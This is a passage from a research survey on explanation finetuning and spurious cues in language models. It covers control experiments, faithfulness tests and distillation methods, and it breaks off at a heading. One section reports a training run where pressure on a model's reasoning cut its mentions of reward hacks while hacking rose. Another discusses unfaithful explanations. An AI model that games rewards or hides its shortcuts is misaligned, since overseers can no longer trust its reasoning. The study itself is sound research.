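The averages are low because positive and negative values cancel out. A correlation of −0.427 is as strong as one of 0.427, so it doesn't show that the model ignored the cue. The negative sign is more likely to come from how the clusters are numbered than from the model learning the reverse of the pattern in its training data, which is hard to believe. The algorithm that sorts the texts into two groups numbers them arbitrarily, so a second run can swap the numbers and flip the sign.

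Without the signs, swapped explanations left the model more reliant on the cue than valid ones, with an average correlation of 0.40 compared with 0.25 on CREAK. Swapped explanations still reduced the correlation about half as much as valid ones on CREAK and about two fifths as much on e-SNLI. All of that reduction came from the length and cluster cues. With the present-tense cue, the correlation rose slightly on CREAK and by about 0.1 on e-SNLI.

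### Swapped explanations with natural cues

Ross and colleagues tested whether explanations work as a regularizer, in which case poor ones should help too. They swapped explanations in 1,000 e-SNLI examples, with the label before the explanation and no planted cue. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, relative to the label-only model, first with valid explanations and then with swapped ones.

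| Test set | BART-base | BART-large | GPT-2-medium | T5-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | +0.2 / −4.7 | +1.1 / −0.6 | +1.1 / −2.0 | +0.3 / −0.7 |
| Hard subset | +1.4 / −4.4 | +2.0 / −2.5 | +3.6 / 0.0 | −0.4 / −2.6 |
| SNLI Hard | −0.2 / −5.6 | +1.6 / −1.8 | +0.6 / −3.7 | −0.1 / −0.8 |
| Counterfactual pairs | +1.0 / −5.6 | +1.8 / −2.1 | +0.8 / −2.5 | +0.6 / −0.2 |
| HANS | +1.0 / −0.2 | +0.4 / +0.9 | +1.4 / +1.0 | −1.1 / +3.0 |

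Except on HANS, swapped explanations always did worse than valid ones and almost always worse than no explanations. For BART-large on the hard subset, valid explanations raised the score by 2.04 points (standard error 0.91), while swapped ones lowered it by 2.51 (standard error 1.60). This is strong evidence against the idea that any added text would have produced the gains.

The results are weaker evidence that swapped explanations made the models rely more on cues, because ordinary accuracy fell too. BART-base lost about as much accuracy on the whole SNLI test set as on its hard subset. The accuracy gap between easy and hard examples grew in all four models, by 0.7 to 4.2 points, but each increase was within two standard errors of zero.

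HANS, which tests reliance on word overlap, is an exception. Training T5-large on valid explanations lowered its accuracy by 1.1 points (standard error 0.2), while training it on swapped explanations raised accuracy by 3.0 points (standard error 1.0). The extra text therefore can't be what caused the drop. The content of the explanations is a more likely cause, since many e-SNLI explanations for entailment just repeat the hypothesis.

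Differences in how the two teams swapped explanations may explain why the swap helped slightly in one study and hurt in the other. Ross and colleagues write that the swapped explanation no longer explains its input, but they don't say whether it came from an example with the same label. If they shuffled freely among three equally common labels, about two thirds of the examples got a reason for the wrong label. The model would then often have learned to follow a label such as "contradiction" with a reason for a different one, such as entailment, which never happened in Ludan and colleagues' version.

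The training data also differed. Slower learning from the labels can help when the labels teach a planted cue, but it lowers accuracy when they mostly teach the task. The difference in data can't be the whole reason, though, because swapped explanations did not clearly harm GPT-3 even without a planted cue. GPT-3 also has more than 400 times as many parameters as BART-large and may be less disrupted by a second, noisy objective. Output order differed too. Given these differences, the two results don't contradict each other, but it isn't known which difference reversed the effect.

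### Explanations of similar length

Ross and colleagues also compared three kinds of genuine explanation, using commonsense questions from ECQA. For example, the answer to one question, about where you would get a dog if you don't have one, is a pet store. The positive explanation is that pet stores sell animals. The negative explanation gives reasons against the wrong options, such as that dogs in a park are strays and that a rug is a floor covering. The combined explanation includes both. The table shows how each kind changed accuracy, in points, with 1,000 training questions.

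| Model | Positive (29 tokens on average) | Combined (62 tokens) | Negative (60 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART-base | 0.0 | −1.4 | −3.5 |
| BART-large | +2.2 | −2.3 | −4.1 |
| GPT-2-medium | +2.3 | +2.6 | +0.9 |
| T5-large | +1.2 | +1.0 | −1.1 |

To rule out length as the cause, the researchers cut the longer explanations off at 96 tokens, the most they had allowed for positive ones. The pattern hardly changed. But the cutoff probably left most negative explanations about twice as long as the positive ones, because the negative ones already averaged well below 96 tokens.

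Comparing combined and negative explanations is the better test because they have nearly the same average length. The combined explanations gave higher accuracy in all four models, by 1.7 to 2.1 points overall and 1.3 to 2.9 points on the hard questions. This favors the content view, since the main difference is that only the combined explanations include the reason for the right answer.

Explanation length may also matter. Both BART models did worse with combined explanations than with positive ones, as loss dilution would predict, but GPT-2-medium and T5-large showed almost no difference. These results provide little evidence about spurious cues, because the few cues found in this dataset may be due to chance.

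### Random text and broken outputs

Kavumba and colleagues went further and replaced the explanations with text unrelated to the task. They finetuned T0 on 20,000 e-SNLI examples with the label first and tested it on ordinary e-SNLI examples. Each score is an average of three runs.

| Text after the label | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 88.4% |
| Original explanation | 91.6% |
| Sentence from a book, similar to the input | 59.1% |
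| Sentence from a book, not similar to the input | 0.04% |
| Random words | 0.00% |
| Random characters | 21.0% |

The paper concludes that explanations need to be related to the input, but these scores are too low to support that. Always answering "neutral" would score about 33%. A model can score 0% only by giving wrong answers systematically or by failing to produce a label that the scoring program can read. The second is far more likely, so the results suggest that the output was malformed rather than that the model had lost the skill.

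The averages may also include failed runs. Two runs at 88.6% and one at zero would average 59.1%, and 88.6% is almost exactly the label-only score. If so, similar but irrelevant sentences did not lower the score in the runs that worked. The score for each run and the share of outputs that contained a label would show whether this happened.

The yes-or-no step in the same study is a more useful control because it gives the model more text about the label but no reason for it. It added about a point, so a little extra supervision about the label can help by itself.

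### Scrambled explanations and key words

Wadhwa and colleagues ran the most varied set of controls, though on small models and without measuring reliance on cues. They had a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model write an explanation for each question, given the correct answer. They then trained three smaller models (GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Gemma-2B) on the answers and explanations. The questions came from CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA and QuaRel, which offer five, four and two answer options per question, respectively. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the three small models.

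| Training | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA | QuaRel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-only | 66.5 | 58.4 | 69.8 |
| Explanation-first | 69.5 | 66.4 | 73.7 |
| Label-first | 72.0 | 70.6 | 76.9 |
| Scrambled, explanation-first | 26.6 | 38.5 | 32.9 |
| Scrambled, label-first | 71.0 | 69.0 | 76.0 |
| 15 key words, label-first | 73.3 | 71.5 | 77.7 |
| 15 key words scrambled, label-first | 72.8 | 71.2 | 77.4 |
| 15 words similar to the answer, label-first | 67.0 | 58.4 | 69.2 |

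Explanations helped more after the label than before it, for every model and dataset. As in other label-first models, these gains must have come through the weights. The researchers also examined GPT-2's layers on test questions that all versions answered correctly. By layer 32, the label-first version gave the right label a probability above 0.6 in 80% of these cases. The explanation-first version reached the same level by layer 39, and the label-only version by layer 44.

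Scrambled explanations kept about 86% of the average gain when they came after the label, but sharply reduced accuracy when they came before it. On QuaRel, the models scored 32.9%, below the 50% expected from guessing between its two options. As with T0, this suggests that the models produced outputs without a usable label.

In another experiment, the researchers replaced most of each explanation's words with a mask symbol and put the explanation before the label. The models often wrote mask symbols until they ran out of space, so low scores for damaged explanations in this position may show only that the models never reached an answer. When the label came first, masking erased the gain only after it had removed more than 60% of the explanation's words.

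The team found the key words with integrated gradients, which estimates how much each word contributes to a model's answer. They applied it to a GPT-2 model trained with the explanation first and kept the 15 highest-scoring tokens out of about 36. For a question about whether a nerd or a bodybuilder could pitch a baseball faster, the key words included "strength", "throw" and "faster". The key words worked slightly better than full explanations, even in random order.

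The key words can include the answer itself, such as the letter B, but that probably isn't why they helped. A model that has just written "B" learns little from copying it. The choice of words matters. Words chosen for their similarity to the answer gave no gain, and words that people picked from the QuaRel explanations raised accuracy to 73.4%, about half the gain from the words that the gradient method picked.

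Finally, the researchers put a row of filler tokens before GPT-2's label. Accuracy improved with up to about 11 tokens, then leveled off and eventually fell, and it never matched the accuracy with real explanations. Extra computation may account for some of the gain from writing the explanation before the label, but apparently not all of it.

### Random words and shorter explanations on a newer model

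Shah and colleagues built similar controls for Mistral-7B, which they trained to rate how natural a conversation sounds. They replaced each explanation with words drawn from a dictionary, from all the explanations in the dataset, or only from explanations with the same rating. The last two controls contain plenty of task vocabulary but nothing about the conversation being rated.

| Added text | Mean squared error, averaged over seven test sets | Share of the improvement kept |
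|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0179 | – |
| Random dictionary words | 0.0168 | About 20% |
| Random words from all explanations | 0.0154 | About 45% |
| Random words from explanations with the same rating | 0.0150 | About 53% |
| Real explanation | 0.0124 | 100% |

Task vocabulary thus produced nearly half of the improvement without any reasoning about the input. Shah and colleagues suggest that the random words prevent overfitting by acting as noise, but noise alone would not explain why dictionary words did so much worse. The results come from one pass through the training data. The experiment also had no planted cue, so a better rating doesn't show that the model relied less on irrelevant features.

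The models also did about as well when the researchers cut the explanations from 150 words or more to between 25 and 50. The explanations usually began with an overall verdict, so the cut removed mostly supporting detail. Shorter explanations save money for anyone paying for training by the token, but this result doesn't separate the effect of length from that of content.

### Training on wrong or irrelevant reasoning

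Since 2025, researchers have tried similar controls on longer chains of reasoning, and some results look much worse for the content view. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes. Before each path, the model wrote a trace, a record of the cells a standard search algorithm had examined. In one version, the researchers paired each maze with the trace of a different maze.

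With 500,000 training mazes, a model trained on paths alone solved 10.0% of new mazes of the same kind. Correct traces raised this to 79.9%, and swapped traces to 83.3%. With another way of generating the training mazes, the model trained on swapped traces solved 95.4% of mazes from a cave-like layout that it had never trained on, compared with 62.1% for the model trained on correct traces. The team reports broadly similar results after finetuning Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model.

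This fits the extra-computation view well, since a trace from another maze can't help locate a wall in this one. It may fit the extra-supervision view too. A swapped trace still shows how coordinates work and which cells are neighbors, which a model trained from scratch has to learn. GPT-3 had already learned English before it was given any explanations, so text that was merely well formed could improve it less.

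When Valmeekam and colleagues swapped only some of the traces, accuracy first fell and then recovered as the swapped share approached 100%. They conclude that consistency matters more than correctness. One possible reason is that a model can learn to use traces that are always relevant or to ignore traces that never are, but can learn neither from a mixture. Human explanations are often mixed in this way, with some giving a real reason and others only restating the label. It is an open question whether this mixture also lowers accuracy.

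Studies of question answering and math don't agree on how much correctness matters:

- *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) paired incorrect reasoning with correct answers. On one question-answering dataset this gave the most accurate final answers, and on two others the accuracy was similar to that with correct reasoning.
- *Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that reasoning written by a stronger model can be better training data than human reasoning, even when it ends in a wrong answer. Such text is closer to what the trained model would write anyway, and many of its steps may be right.
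- *Hint Tuning* (2026) compared 1,000 reasoning examples with the 421 that reached a correct answer and found the full set more useful. The filter had removed many long attempts at hard problems, so the two sets differed in size and difficulty as well as correctness.
- *Reasoning Towards Fairness* (2025) found the opposite on tests of social bias. Llama 3.1 8B did best after training only on reasoning that led to correct answers, worse on the full set and worst on reasoning that led to wrong answers.

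The fairness tests are the most relevant to spurious cues, and their results favor correct content. The other results show that reasoning with a wrong conclusion can still be useful. They are a poor guide to swapped explanations, because flawed reasoning is usually still about the right problem.

### Checking the predictions

The controls test the four views unevenly. Most of them measured ordinary accuracy, and only one used a planted cue:

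| Change | Effect on robustness to cues | Effect on ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped explanations | A quarter to two fifths of the gain remained with planted cues; mostly harmful with natural cues | Harmful in small NLI models; the full gain remained in mazes |
| Scrambled explanations | Not tested | Most of the gain remained with the label first; broken output with the explanation first |
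| Filler tokens | Not tested | A smaller gain than from explanations |
| Label-first output | Not compared directly with explanation-first | A larger gain than from explanation-first |

The view that explanations help through their content is best supported by the tests involving cues. With a planted cue, swapped explanations lost most of their value, so extra text could not have been the main source of the gain. The scrambling results suggest that much of the useful content lies in individual words rather than the argument they form.

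Extra supervision seems to help, though less than the explanations' content does. It can account for the gains from random task words and from the yes-or-no step, but not for the losses that swapped explanations caused in label-first NLI models, unless those losses occurred because the swapped explanations gave reasons for the wrong label.

Extra computation can't explain any gain when the model gives the label before the explanation, which was the better order in Wadhwa and colleagues' experiments. It could plausibly explain part of the gains from filler and from the maze traces. It probably contributes little in classification with a planted cue, because swapped explanations give the model just as many tokens before the label but kept well under half of the gain.

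T5-large did worse on HANS when trained on valid explanations than on swapped ones, which gives some support to the view that explanations offer no general protection. That view mainly predicts that good explanations will appear alongside labels driven by spurious cues. These controls can't test that prediction because they change the training text, not the explanation that the finished model reads.

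### The missing experiment

None of these studies varied the cue, the output order and the type of explanation together. An experiment that did could use one task and two training sets of 1,000 examples, only one of which contains a planted cue. For each set and each output order, the researchers would train with five kinds of text: valid explanations, explanations swapped within a label, explanations swapped regardless of label, scrambled explanations and filler. Running these 20 versions and two label-only baselines five times each would take 110 training runs.

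This is a modest number for small open models, since Ross and colleagues trained more than 700. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) describes 361 versions of a model, which differ in whether the reasoning or the answer is wrong, the type and position of the error, and how much of the data contains errors. A similar grid would work for explanations and cues.

The researchers could swap explanations only between examples whose explanations are equally long, and use filler of the same length. The label would then have the same share of the loss in every version except the label-only baselines. A second set of runs could restore the label's full weight in the loss, to measure how much diluting it affects the results. The researchers should also count outputs without a readable label separately, since otherwise a formatting failure would look like a loss of skill.

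If valid explanations beat swapped ones when a cue is present, whether the model writes the explanation before or after its answer, their content must help at least partly by changing the model's weights. If they did better only when the explanation came first, that would mean the model needs to write the explanation before it answers. If explanations swapped regardless of label still made the model rely less on the cue without lowering its accuracy, that would support Ludan and colleagues' guess that irrelevant text distracts a model from the cue.

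## Whether the written explanation decides the label

An explanation-first model may use its explanation to pick a label, or it may pick the label from the input without using the explanation. The hypothetical model that writes sensibly about batteries but labels reviews by whether they mention a price does the latter. Swapping or scrambling the training explanations doesn't show which is happening. A more direct test is to edit a trained model's explanation and see whether the label changes to match.

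### Faithfulness and how to test it

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what led the model to its label, and plausible if it gives a reader a convincing reason for the label. A model could write the same plausible explanation whether or not it used that explanation to choose the label.

Wang and colleagues define faithfulness in two ways for their arithmetic models. The weaker definition requires only that the written step and the answer be correct. The stronger one also requires the answer to depend on the step, so that changing the step changes the answer accordingly. A model that writes a correct step but computes the answer directly from the problem meets only the weaker definition.

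For a text classifier, the stronger test could work like this:

1. The model reads an input *x*, writes an explanation *e* and picks a label.
2. The experimenter replaces *e* with *e′*, which supports a different label, and leaves *x* alone.
3. The model picks a label again, given *x* and *e′*.
4. After many inputs, the experimenter computes the non-flip rate:

non-flip rate = inputs whose label stayed the same / inputs tested

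A high rate means that the explanation has little influence on the label, but only if the replacement explanation supports a different label. If the new explanation praises the screen instead of the battery, the review is still positive and the label should stay the same.

A low non-flip rate doesn't clear the model of relying on a cue, because the label can depend on both the explanation and the cue. To separate them, the experimenter has to vary both. In this invented example, each cell gives the share of reviews that a model labels positive:

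| | Explanation praises the product | Explanation complains |
|---|---|---|
| Review mentions a price | 95% | 60% |
| Review mentions no price | 50% | 10% |

Changing the explanation moves the share by 35 to 40 points, so the model uses the explanation. Adding a price while holding the explanation fixed moves it by 45 to 50 points, so the cue has a larger effect. The table doesn't show whether a price in the review could also lead the model to write a favorable explanation, which the label could then follow faithfully.

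### Small models that answer from the question

Bypassed explanations are a well-known problem in distillation, where a small "student" model trains on explanations and answers written by a large "teacher". Xie, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation*, argue that many of the teacher's explanations add nothing to the question or don't support the answer. The student can then lower its loss by learning a direct link from question to answer. As a result, it may write a correct explanation but give a wrong answer, or the reverse.

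One remedy is counterfactual training, which *SCOTT* (2023) uses to make the student's answers follow its reasoning. The student also trains on explanations that lead to a different answer, and learns to give that answer. In its simplest form, the loss has two parts:

L(factual) = −log p(e | x) − log p(y | x, e)

L(counterfactual) = −log p(y′ | x, e′)

Here *e′* is an explanation that supports another label *y′*. The counterfactual part penalizes only the label, so the student doesn't learn to write *e′*.

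Training on examples where the explanation contradicts the review, and the target label matches the explanation, provides evidence that the explanation decides the label, which ordinary explanation finetuning lacks. Suppose a review praises a battery and mentions a price, but the supplied explanation says the writer is angry about the battery, and the target label is "negative". A model that labels by price and gives "positive" a probability of 99% has a loss of −log 0.01, or 4.6, on this example, while a model that follows the explanation has a loss near zero.

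The drawback is that the student learns to follow an explanation even when the input contradicts it. If it writes a bad explanation, it will then give a bad answer that it might otherwise have avoided.

Xie and colleagues' own method, CoPeD, never trains the student to answer from a wrong explanation. It works as follows:

1. The teacher, GPT-3.5, writes a correct and an incorrect explanation for each question, with similar reasoning but different conclusions. An explanation counts as correct if it ends in the right answer.
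2. In the answering task, the student sees the question and learns to write the correct explanation, the words "the rationale is right" and the answer.
3. In the correction task, the student sees the question, the incorrect explanation and the words "the rationale is wrong", and learns to write the correct explanation.

The total loss is

L = (1 − α) · L(answering) + α · L(correction)

with α set to 0.5. CoPeD also gives each example in the answering task a weight. If L(e) is the loss on the explanation and L(y) the loss on the answer, the weight is proportional to

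exp( −[L(e) + L(y) + |L(e) − L(y)|] / τ )

where τ controls how much the weights differ. The sum in the brackets is simply twice the larger of the two losses. With τ = 5, the best value in their tests, an example with losses of 1.0 and 0.2 gets about 2.2 times the weight of one with losses of 1.0 and 3.0. Xie and colleagues intend this to favor examples whose explanation supports the answer. But the answer loss is also low when the student can guess the answer from the question, so the weighting may favor shortcut examples too.

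CoPeD's two tasks also don't require the student to use its explanation. In the answering task, the explanation and the question always point to the same answer, and the correction task has no answer. A student could therefore fit all of this data by writing good explanations but answering from the question alone. CoPeD may still make the explanation easier to use, but unlike counterfactual training, it doesn't penalize the student for bypassing it.

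Xie and colleagues trained student models on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 difficult reasoning tasks, and tested them on held-out questions from that collection and on four other tests, including exam questions. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the four other tests averaged. CasCoD is an earlier method that splits training into two connected steps to weaken the direct link from question to answer.

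| Training | Llama 2 7B, BIG-Bench Hard | Llama 2 7B, other tests | Mistral 7B, BIG-Bench Hard | Mistral 7B, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard distillation | 58.5 | 40.7 | 72.5 | 48.9 |
| SCOTT | 43.1 | 28.7 | 31.9 | 38.2 |
| CasCoD | 60.2 | 47.3 | 70.5 | 59.4 |
| CoPeD | 69.8 | 48.7 | 75.2 | 57.7 |

The other tests matter more here, because a link the student learned from BIG-Bench Hard is less likely to work on them. CoPeD beat standard distillation by 8 to 9 points on these tests, but scored about the same as CasCoD. SCOTT did worse than standard distillation everywhere. One reason could be that it faithfully followed bad explanations, though some of the baseline scores come from an earlier paper and the training conditions may have differed.

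These accuracies don't show whether the explanations decided the answers. To measure faithfulness, Xie and colleagues used two language models to judge whether each explanation supported the student's answer. On average, 81.2% of CoPeD's explanations passed, compared with 74.2% for standard distillation and 86.8% for the teacher. If these judgments are right, nearly a fifth of CoPeD's answers didn't follow from the explanation before them. The rest were consistent with their explanations, but the test doesn't show whether the explanations decided them.

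### Skipping steps in arithmetic

Wang and colleagues changed the written steps, and their runs with more errors in the steps than in the problems show why a model would learn to ignore its steps. In those runs, the model got about 90% of the answers right while it relied on the step, and about 99% once it computed the answer from the problem. In between, it became very uncertain whenever the problem and the step conflicted. Five-layer transformers went through these stages much faster than three-layer ones. If free-text explanations are often vague or wrong, a classifier could learn to ignore them for a similar reason.

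The researchers then tested whether a shortcut makes skipping more likely. The problems had the form (a − b) × c or (a + b) × c, and the written step replaced the part in parentheses with its value *d*, leaving d × c. All arithmetic was modulo 38 (keeping only the remainder after division by 38). Shortcut problems had *c* equal to 0, 2 or 19, which Wang and colleagues say makes the answer very likely to be 0. The researchers replaced *d* with a random number and compared the non-flip rate on 1,000 shortcut problems with the rate on 1,000 ordinary ones.

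They conclude that the models skipped the step more often when a shortcut was available. They write that the non-flip rate was lower on shortcut problems, which by their own definition would mean less skipping, but two other measures in the paper do point towards more skipping.

A bigger problem is that replacing *d* often makes no difference to these answers. If *c* is 0, the answer is 0 whatever *d* is. The next table shows how often a model that always used the step would keep its answer:

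| Value of *c* | Possible answers | Expected non-flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Only 0 | 100% |
| 19 | 0 or 19 | 50% |
| 2 | 19 even numbers | 5% |
| Average of these three | | 52% |
| Average of all 38 values | | 8% |

A perfectly faithful model would therefore have a much higher non-flip rate on the shortcut problems without skipping anything. The other two measures have the same flaw. One tracks how much the answer probabilities change when *d* is replaced. The other counts right answers that follow wrong steps, and right answers are easy to get when the wrong step doesn't matter.

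The shortcut isn't a spurious cue either, because multiplying by 0 always makes the answer 0. A better test would use training problems in which *c* = 5, for example, usually went with an answer of 0. The answer would still depend on *d*, so a model that used the step would change its answer when *d* changed. Until someone runs such a test, the experiments with errors in the data are better evidence that training can teach a model to bypass its own steps.

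### Finding shortcut examples from their gradients

Another approach is to look for training examples that teach the direct link and reduce their influence. The method in *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, called SART, uses gradients. An example's gradient describes how training on it would change the model's weights. SART computes two numbers for each example *s*:

A(s) = the cosine similarity between the example's gradient and the gradient on a validation set

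R(s) = size of the gradients from answer tokens / size of the gradients from all output tokens

*A* runs from −1 to 1. It is low if learning from the example would not help on the validation set, which must contain problems that the shortcut doesn't solve. *R* is high if the example mostly teaches the model what to answer instead of how to reason. The two numbers give a score and a weight:

S(s) = max(0, 0.3 − A(s)) + max(0, R(s) − 0.5)

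w(s) = exp(−3 · S(s))

An example with A = −0.1 and R = 0.7 has a score of 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, so its weight in training falls from 1 to about 0.17.

SART also changes the gradients. If *A* is below 0.3, it removes the part of the example's gradient that lies along the validation gradient. This makes sense when *A* is negative, because the removed part would have made the model worse on the validation set, but when *A* is between 0 and 0.3, the removed part would have helped. If *R* is above 0.5, SART halves the gradient from the answer tokens.

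The researchers trained a transformer with 3.2 million parameters on three artificial tasks. In one, the model had to decide whether two numbers add up to at least 10, and the shortcut was to check whether the first number is at least 5. Of the 2,000 training examples for each task, 70% followed the shortcut rule and 30% the true rule. On test examples where the two rules disagree, accuracy averaged 19.4% after standard finetuning and 87.9% with SART. Changing only the weights or only the gradients gave about 40% accuracy.

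Better detection doesn't explain this gain. SART scored 0.64 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of flagged examples that were shortcuts with the share of shortcuts that were flagged. A simple filter that removed examples on which the model was very confident scored 0.69, but its accuracy on the same test examples was only 54.6%.

SART also had the major advantage of 500 validation examples per task that all followed the true rule. On e-SNLI, adding about 50 examples that contradicted a planted cue helped GPT-3 as much as 1,000 explanations did. A useful baseline would train on the validation examples directly.

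It is also unclear how well the method would transfer to free-text explanations. With 29 explanation tokens and one label token, *R* exceeds 0.5 only if the label token's gradient is larger than the explanation tokens' gradients combined. This half of the score could therefore miss a shortcut example that has a long explanation. Because SART's tests didn't change the written steps, they also don't show whether its models used those steps.

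### Training a model to stop mentioning shortcuts

A model's written text can change without its behavior changing to match. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that was not part of any production model. Google analyzed the run to estimate what happens when training acts directly on a model's written reasoning. The shortcuts in this run were reward hacks, which get a high score without doing the task as intended.

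During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of hacks also grew by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, and openly discussed ones would have fallen from about 89 to 80. The model still mentioned most of its hacks, but anyone judging progress by the vocabulary would have seen a large improvement while the behavior got worse.

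In a comparable run where Google hid the model's thoughts, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. Google takes this as evidence that direct pressure on the thoughts made the model mention its hacks less. The result doesn't show that the pressure made the hacks more common.

The case differs from explanation finetuning in three ways. Google used reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from the scores of its own solutions, whereas a finetuned classifier learns to imitate existing explanations and labels. Google's run also put direct pressure on the reasoning, which can reward a model for leaving something out. Finally, the shortcuts were actions the model took to satisfy a grader rather than features of an input text.

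But finetuning can also teach a model to omit a cue from its explanations without any such pressure. People who explain why a post is offensive don't write "because it contains an @ sign", so a model that imitates them learns not to mention usernames. If the labels in its training data correlate with the @ sign, the model still learns to use usernames to choose a label.

### Plausible explanations and reliance on a cue

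A plausible explanation shows that the model can produce a reason that fits the input. This is some evidence that the model could apply the task rule, but only weak evidence that it did. The absence of the cue from the explanation is hardly evidence that the model applied the rule if the training explanations never mentioned the cue. A mismatch between the explanation and the label is more informative. If a model explains that a post is friendly and then labels it offensive, something other than the explanation probably decided the label.

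Training can make explanations more faithful. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka, 2025) studies models that give the label before the explanation. Replacing the explanation can't affect the label in these models, so the researchers edited the input instead. In one version of the test, the model named the word that mattered most for its label, and the explanation counted as faithful if hiding that word changed the label.

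One study built its training data by hiding each word of an input in turn and measuring how much the probability of the model's own label fell. The word with the largest effect became the explanation. After training on 50,000 such examples, a 7-billion-parameter model's explanations on a sentiment task passed the faithfulness test 30.0% of the time, up from 12.0%. Faithfulness rose in 15 of the 18 combinations of two models, three tasks and three explanation styles. Scores are low partly because the test is strict, since a label often depends on more than one word.

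The models' classification accuracy did not change significantly. They had become better at reporting what they relied on, but there was no sign that they relied on better evidence. A faithful explanation from a classifier that relies on the @ sign would mention it, which would help someone find the cue but would not stop the classifier from relying on it.

A defender of explanation finetuning can reply that a model can become more robust even if its explanations are unfaithful. Learning to explain can change the weights that produce the label, whether or not the model uses the explanation it has just written. Wang and colleagues' models even became more accurate when they stopped using their steps. Label-first models, which can't use their written explanations, also gained accuracy in several experiments. GPT-3's labels correlated less with the planted cues, and this result holds whether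 or not the explanations affected the labels, because it was measured on the labels themselves.

This reply is sound, but it means users can't rely on the explanations to tell when the defense has failed. When it fails, as it did with username mentions, the model may still write sensible explanations. Users would have to test the labels instead, for example by adding or removing a suspected cue and checking whether the label changes. That requires some idea of what the cue might be, and explanation finetuning was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

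## Other tasks, new data and current reasoning models

Most of the evidence on whether explanation finetuning reduces reliance on cues comes from four tasks with planted cues and from the natural cues in SNLI. Later studies cover many more tasks and newer models, but few of them measured reliance on a cue. Their results concern three different outcomes:

- ordinary accuracy, on test examples from the same source as the training data
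- accuracy on new datasets or tasks that the model did not train on
- reliance on a cue or another irrelevant feature, which experimenters measure by varying the feature or by using a challenge set

A gain in one of these doesn't imply a gain in the others. In the invented product reviews, a model that labels by price has high ordinary accuracy as long as the test reviews have the same skew as the training reviews. It would do badly on reviews from elsewhere, but a model that ignores prices might also do badly there because the new reviews are harder to interpret. Only a test that varies the cue can distinguish the two models.

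### Accuracy and calibration on 18 datasets

The broadest study of ordinary accuracy is *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers finetuned LLaMA-2-7B, an open model from Meta, on each of 18 datasets, with and without explanations. The tasks included math problems, sentiment, paraphrases and NLI. For each dataset, GPT-3.5 wrote explanations for 20,000 training examples, and the researchers kept only those that ended in the right answer. The model learned to write the explanation before the answer.

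Across the 18 datasets, explanations raised accuracy by more than 40 points on all four math datasets and also helped on two sets of science exam questions. They lowered accuracy on 11 of the other 12, which are mostly classification tasks. The exception appears to be CREAK, which Zhu and colleagues later group with two of the datasets that gained. If so, explanations lowered accuracy on Adversarial NLI, where Kavumba and colleagues had reported large gains with the label placed before the explanation.

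Zhu and colleagues also measured calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a well-calibrated model is 80% confident in each of 100 answers, about 80 of them are right. The researchers sampled ten outputs for each question, took the most common answer and used its share of the ten as the confidence. They then sorted the answers into groups with similar confidence and computed the expected calibration error:

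ECE = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy in the group − average confidence in the group|

For example, suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence, of which 80% are right, and 40 answers with 60% confidence, of which 60% are right. The error is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

Finetuning with explanations produced better calibration than label-only finetuning on 12 of the 18 datasets. Accuracy must have fallen on at least five of those 12. On the five datasets with the largest calibration improvements, the average calibration error was 0.506 after label-only finetuning and 0.059 after explanation finetuning. The researchers suggest that a label-only model can keep lowering its training loss by becoming more confident in answers it already gets right, while explanations give it other text to fit. If so, the loss dilution described earlier reduces overconfidence.

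The improvement in calibration closely followed the change in accuracy, with a correlation of 0.968 across the datasets:

reduction in ECE = 0.75 × change in accuracy + 0.046

This line predicts better calibration unless accuracy falls by more than about six points. Part of the relationship is arithmetic. If a model is overconfident in every group, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so a gain in accuracy at the same confidence lowers ECE by an equal amount.

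A model can be well calibrated and still rely on a spurious cue. If price mentions match positive reviews 90% of the time in both the training and test data, a model that labels by price with 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated. Its confidence becomes misleading only on data where that percentage is different.

### Harder tasks gain more

Zhu and colleagues argue that both effects depend on how difficult the task is. They tried three measures of difficulty and compared each with the change in accuracy from explanations:

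| Measure of difficulty | Correlation with the change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Average length of GPT-3.5's explanations | 0.00 |
| Average length of explanations by the original LLaMA-2 | 0.71 |
| Low accuracy after label-only finetuning | 0.93 |

From the last measure they derived a rule for predicting the effect of explanations. The paper prints it with a plus sign, which would predict gains on every task and the largest gains on the easiest ones. The trend they report requires a minus:

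change in accuracy = 0.673 − 0.803 × label-only accuracy

The rule predicts a gain of 19 points for a task with 60% label-only accuracy, no net change at about 84%, and a loss of 9 points at 95%. Without a planted cue, GPT-3's accuracy changed in the predicted direction on three of four tasks. The exception was SBIC, where explanations lowered accuracy from 79%.

The correlation of 0.93 probably overstates how well difficulty predicts the effect. Label-only accuracy is the measure of difficulty, but it is also used to calculate the effect, which is the explanation model's accuracy minus the label-only model's. A label-only run that does well by luck therefore makes a task look easier and the effect of explanations look smaller. A model at 95% also can't gain more than five points. The length of LLaMA-2's explanations avoids these problems and still predicts the effect fairly well, but the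 four math datasets have such large gains that they may account for much of the trend.

Even if the rule holds, it describes ordinary accuracy. A planted cue makes the training labels easier to predict, so a task can look easy in training while the model learns to rely on the cue.

### Why explanations lowered accuracy

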